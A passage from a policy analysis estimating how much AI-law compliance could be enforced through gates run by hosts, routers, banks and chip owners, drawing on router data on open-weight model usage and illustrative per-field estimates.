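The range is wide, but even the high case leaves about half of the duties to people, documents and courts. Better hardware would make little difference. A boundary that nobody could defeat would raise the middle estimate from 25% to 28%. If, in addition, no chip could run without an outsider's licence, the value for outside control would rise to 1 and the estimate to 40%. The estimate would go no higher because software still couldn't determine whether the other 60% of duties had been met.

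Multiplying averages can mislead when the shares are correlated. Suppose half of all occasions are payments, where 70% of duties are decidable and outsiders have control 95% of the time. The other half are hiring decisions, where the figures are 10% and 45%. The averages are still 40% and 70%, but the enforceable share is 32%, because the decidable duties mostly arise where outsiders have control. If the two outside-control figures were swapped, the enforceable share would be 18%.

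The estimate is also an upper limit, because it assumes that every outsider who could run a gate does so and that the gate contains the right rule. Most cloud companies and AI providers have no duty to check whether their customers comply with the AI Act, and many would not want to.

### How much use goes to open-weight models

The best public data on which models people use come from routers, services that pass a developer's requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, publishes monthly figures from its router, AI Gateway. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) cover June and July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols,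 2026) gives Vercel's August figures.

| Period | Router | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 1 December 2025 | OpenRouter | 31% | not given |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | under 4% |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | Vaughan-Nichols, from Vercel's data | 56% | 14% |
| Week of 23 November 2026 | OpenRouter | 78% | just over 25% |

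On 22 August open-weight models reached 62% of Vercel's tokens, a record for a single day.

Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4% of revenue. Estimates of use disagree partly because use is changing quickly. In December 2025, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues), an earlier study of OpenRouter's data, described the balance as an equilibrium at roughly 30% open-weight. Within a year, the open-weight share had more than doubled. Any estimate of outside control based on these figures may be out of date within months.

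A high open-weight share does not mean that people are running models on their own machines. Every token in the table passed through a router, and then through a company that ran the model. Either could have refused the request. Vercel's June and July shares count only tokens from four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, that serve their own models through the gateway. Anyone can download those models, but in these cases the developer was running them and could have put a gate in front of them. (A European regulator might find it hard to make a Chinese developer do so.)

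Router data can't measure the share of AI use under outside control, because that share is 100% for the traffic they cover. They also leave out much other traffic. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that OpenRouter's figures exclude models running on people's own laptops and servers, where small models are probably common. The post was responding to the 2025 study, but the same gap affects the 2026 figures. Tunguz, an investor, notes that OpenRouter's rankings also exclude requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Including local use would lower the estimate of outside control, while including direct use would raise it.

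### How much of that use is self-hosted

If open-weight models handle a fraction o of all use, and people run a fraction s of that on machines they control themselves, then

outside control = 1 − o × s

If open-weight models account for one third of all use (o), as Mozilla's figure suggests, and half of that use is self-hosted, the share of use under outside control is about 0.83. The illustrative share of 0.7 would follow if open-weight models accounted for 60% of all use and half of that was self-hosted. Even if OpenRouter's 78% open-weight share applied to the whole market, the share under outside control would fall to 0.5 only if nearly two thirds of open-weight use were self-hosted.

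The router figures don't measure s, but some indirect evidence suggests it is fairly low for businesses. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) hypothesizes that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they start hosting them. It cites the growth of specialist hosts, which run open models for customers. One of them, Fireworks, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter averaged about 36 trillion a day in its busiest reported week, so a single host may handle more than the whole router. The two totals could overlap, since routers send some of their traffic to hosts.

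Fireworks also says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. A company can therefore have its own version of an open model without owning a GPU, which removes one reason to self-host. Secrecy and avoiding a gate are still reasons to self-host.

The formula needs two corrections. A self-hosted agent that pays suppliers still depends on a bank, so some self-hosted use is under outside control. If this were true of a fifth of self-hosted use, the estimate would rise from 0.7 to 0.76. The second correction would lower the estimate. When an AI laboratory uses its own closed model on its own machines, no outsider can restrain it, but the formula counts that use as controlled.

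### How much control a host has

A US government order in June 2026 showed how completely the developer of a closed model can control access to it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. An export-control directive took effect three days later, and Anthropic suspended access until 1 July, leaving customers without the model because they had no copy of their own. Vercel found that nine in ten of the teams using the model in July had not used it before the suspension.

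GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, came out in the same month. A government could order hosts in its own country to stop serving such a model, but it couldn't recall the copies, and customers could move to a host in another country.

Customers have many hosts to choose from. The number of companies serving models through OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year. Fifty of them serve the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at prices from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens, according to Zhang (2026) in *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户*, an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr. If one host adopted a strict gate, a customer could move to any of the other 49. On Vercel's gateway, customers can switch models by changing one line of code. Unless a common rule covers all hosts, outside control over an open-weight model is therefore only as strict as the least careful host the customer can reach.

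Such a rule could apply to the owners of the chips instead. A few large technology companies own much of the world's AI computing capacity, and many smaller hosts rent from them. Because far fewer companies own the machines than serve models on them, a regulator could deal with the owners much more easily than with every host and customer. But an owner that rents out a machine often knows little about the work done on it, and the largest owners also develop and use AI themselves. When Google runs Gemini on its own chips, Google controls both the weights and the machine, so there may be no outside party involved.

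Compliance could also be checked at routers, the services that pass agents' requests to AI models. *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Stripe, a payments company, bought OpenRouter in November. Stripe can now refuse some agents access to a model and block some of their payments. It has no control over an agent that uses another router and another payment company.

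According to Zhang's summary of the report, accounts that require hosts not to store their prompts and answers generated 22% of spending on OpenRouter, up from 9% a year earlier. A host could still check these accounts' requests as they arrived, but an auditor would have no text to examine afterwards.

### Tokens, money, deployers or harm?

A supplier who says that a gate covers 70% of AI use should specify the unit of use. Tokens are the easiest unit to count but probably the worst for this purpose, because agents reread their earlier instructions and files at every step. In October the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request. By November agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. The host had already processed and stored for reuse about nine tenths of the text that agents sent to models. An agent might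 read an invoice a hundred times before making one payment, and the approval rule applies only to the payment.

The market looks nearly the opposite when measured by spending. Zhang reports that in software work on OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 3.5% of tokens and 27% of spending. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 33% of the tokens at about a thirtieth of the price. Spending may be a better guide to how much depends on the answer, because customers tend to pay more when mistakes are serious. In June, Anthropic received at least 72% of Vercel's spending on coding, back-office agents and app generation. Back-office agents, which would include our company's payment agent, accounted for 5% of tokens and 14% of spending.

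Even by this measure, closed models' share is falling. In January, Anthropic received 76% of programming spending on OpenRouter. By November its share was 39%, and Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek together had 34%, up from 4% a year earlier. Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, so its spending figures only estimate what customers paid.

Counting deployers gives different answers again, depending on who counts as one:

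- In June about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production.
- In July 6.1% of the businesses that buy AI through Ramp, a corporate spending platform, paid for services that host open models, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. In January it was 4.5%.
- In a survey by SlashData, 79% of developers adding AI to their products used open models and 71% used closed ones. Of those users, 51% ran the open models in production and 63% the closed ones. That works out at about 40% of all the developers for open models and 45% for closed.

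Whether a regulator measures coverage by spending or by number of deployers matters because spending is concentrated. The top 1% of spenders in Ramp's data account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to a September article by Fortune (2026). Gates for those customers alone would cover most of the spending but leave out 99% of the deployers. That may be a sensible start for a rule about large financial losses, but it would be a poor one for a rule on hiring, where an applicant rejected by a small firm has the same rights as one rejected by a bank.

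Regulators want to reduce harm, which can be even more concentrated than spending. Suppose that out of 100 violations, 99 cause €1,000 of damage each and one causes €1 million. A gate that stops only the 99 prevents 99% of violations but 9% of the damage. Whether severity strengthens or weakens the case for gates depends on the kind of harm. Costly accidents probably happen mostly in expensive business uses, where closed models are strong and someone else runs the model. A deliberate attacker with serious plans, however, has a reason to avoid a host's checks and the money to rent or buy a machine.

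### Why a gate can cover most use and miss most violations

People who intend to break a rule are more likely to choose a model without a gate. This selection effect can make coverage figures very misleading.

Suppose that 95% of use passes through a gate and 1% of that use is unlawful. In the other 5%, 20% is unlawful. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 10,000 uses:

- 9,500 reach the gate, and 95 of them are unlawful;
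- 500 don't, and 100 of them are unlawful.

The gate covers 95% of use but only 95 of the 195 violations, or about 49%. If half of the people it blocks switch to an ungated model and commit the violation there, the gate prevents about 24% of all violations.

In general, if a fraction g of use is under outside control, and the remaining use breaks the rule r times as often, the share of violations under outside control is

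g ÷ (g + (1 − g) × r)

The next table applies this to the middle estimate, g = 0.7, and keeps the other two values at 0.4 and 0.9. Keeping them there is generous, because people who plan a violation will also look for duties that the software checks badly.

| How often uncontrolled use breaks the rule, compared with controlled use | Violations under outside control | Violations a gate could stop |
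|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 82% | 30% |
| Equally often | 70% | 25% |
| 5 times as often | 32% | 11% |
| 20 times as often | 10% | 4% |

The selection effect can matter more than any other factor in the estimate. Going from equal rates to a ratio of 20 cuts the result by a factor of more than six, while going across the whole range assumed for decidable duties changes it by a factor of 2.4.

A ratio of 20 may not hold for every rule, however. A hospital may run an open model on its own server to protect patient privacy, and its use might well be more lawful than average. Many breaches are also accidental, and someone who doesn't know a rule exists has no reason to avoid the gate. The ratio could be close to 1 for forgotten approvals and missing labels, but it is probably far higher for fraud or fake intimate images. A regulator could estimate it by inspecting a random sample of companies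 with and without gates, though the people with the most to hide would be the hardest to sample.

### Which fields come out high and which low

An average over all of AI law leaves out most of what a regulator needs to know. The values below are again illustrative and describe shares of use before any selection effect.

| Field | Decidable duties | Outside control | Boundaries that hold | Enforceable share |
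|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments through banks | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 60% |
| Marking AI-generated images | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Orders for synthetic DNA | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Hiring | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 11% |
| Writing malicious code | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Secret training by a state | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | under 1% |

Payments come out highest because amounts and approvals are easy to check and every transfer needs the bank.

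Marking scores almost as well by share of use but would score much worse by share of violations, because someone who wants to pass off a fake as real will choose a generator that doesn't add the mark. At a ratio of 20, outside control would fall from 0.7 to 0.1, and the result from 50% to about 8%. The payments figure would fall less, since a fraudster still needs a bank.

DNA suppliers control whether DNA is shipped almost as firmly as banks control whether payments go through, but the weak point is that many suppliers don't screen their customers well. A binding law could improve screening fairly quickly.

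Little hiring compliance could be enforced this way, because most of the duties require evidence or judgement and the employer controls the decision. A stronger processor or a better key service would not solve either problem.

To detect malicious code, the software has to determine what the code is for, whereas to detect secret training it only has to count operations. But in the case of secret training, the state may control everything and everyone inside the boundary.

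Banks and some DNA suppliers were already checking requests before AI agents were involved, so enforcing compliance through gates in those fields would mostly mean extending existing checks to agents. In hiring, a regulator would first have to create an outside party whose consent the employer needs. That would require changing the law, which would be a much larger step than adding new software.
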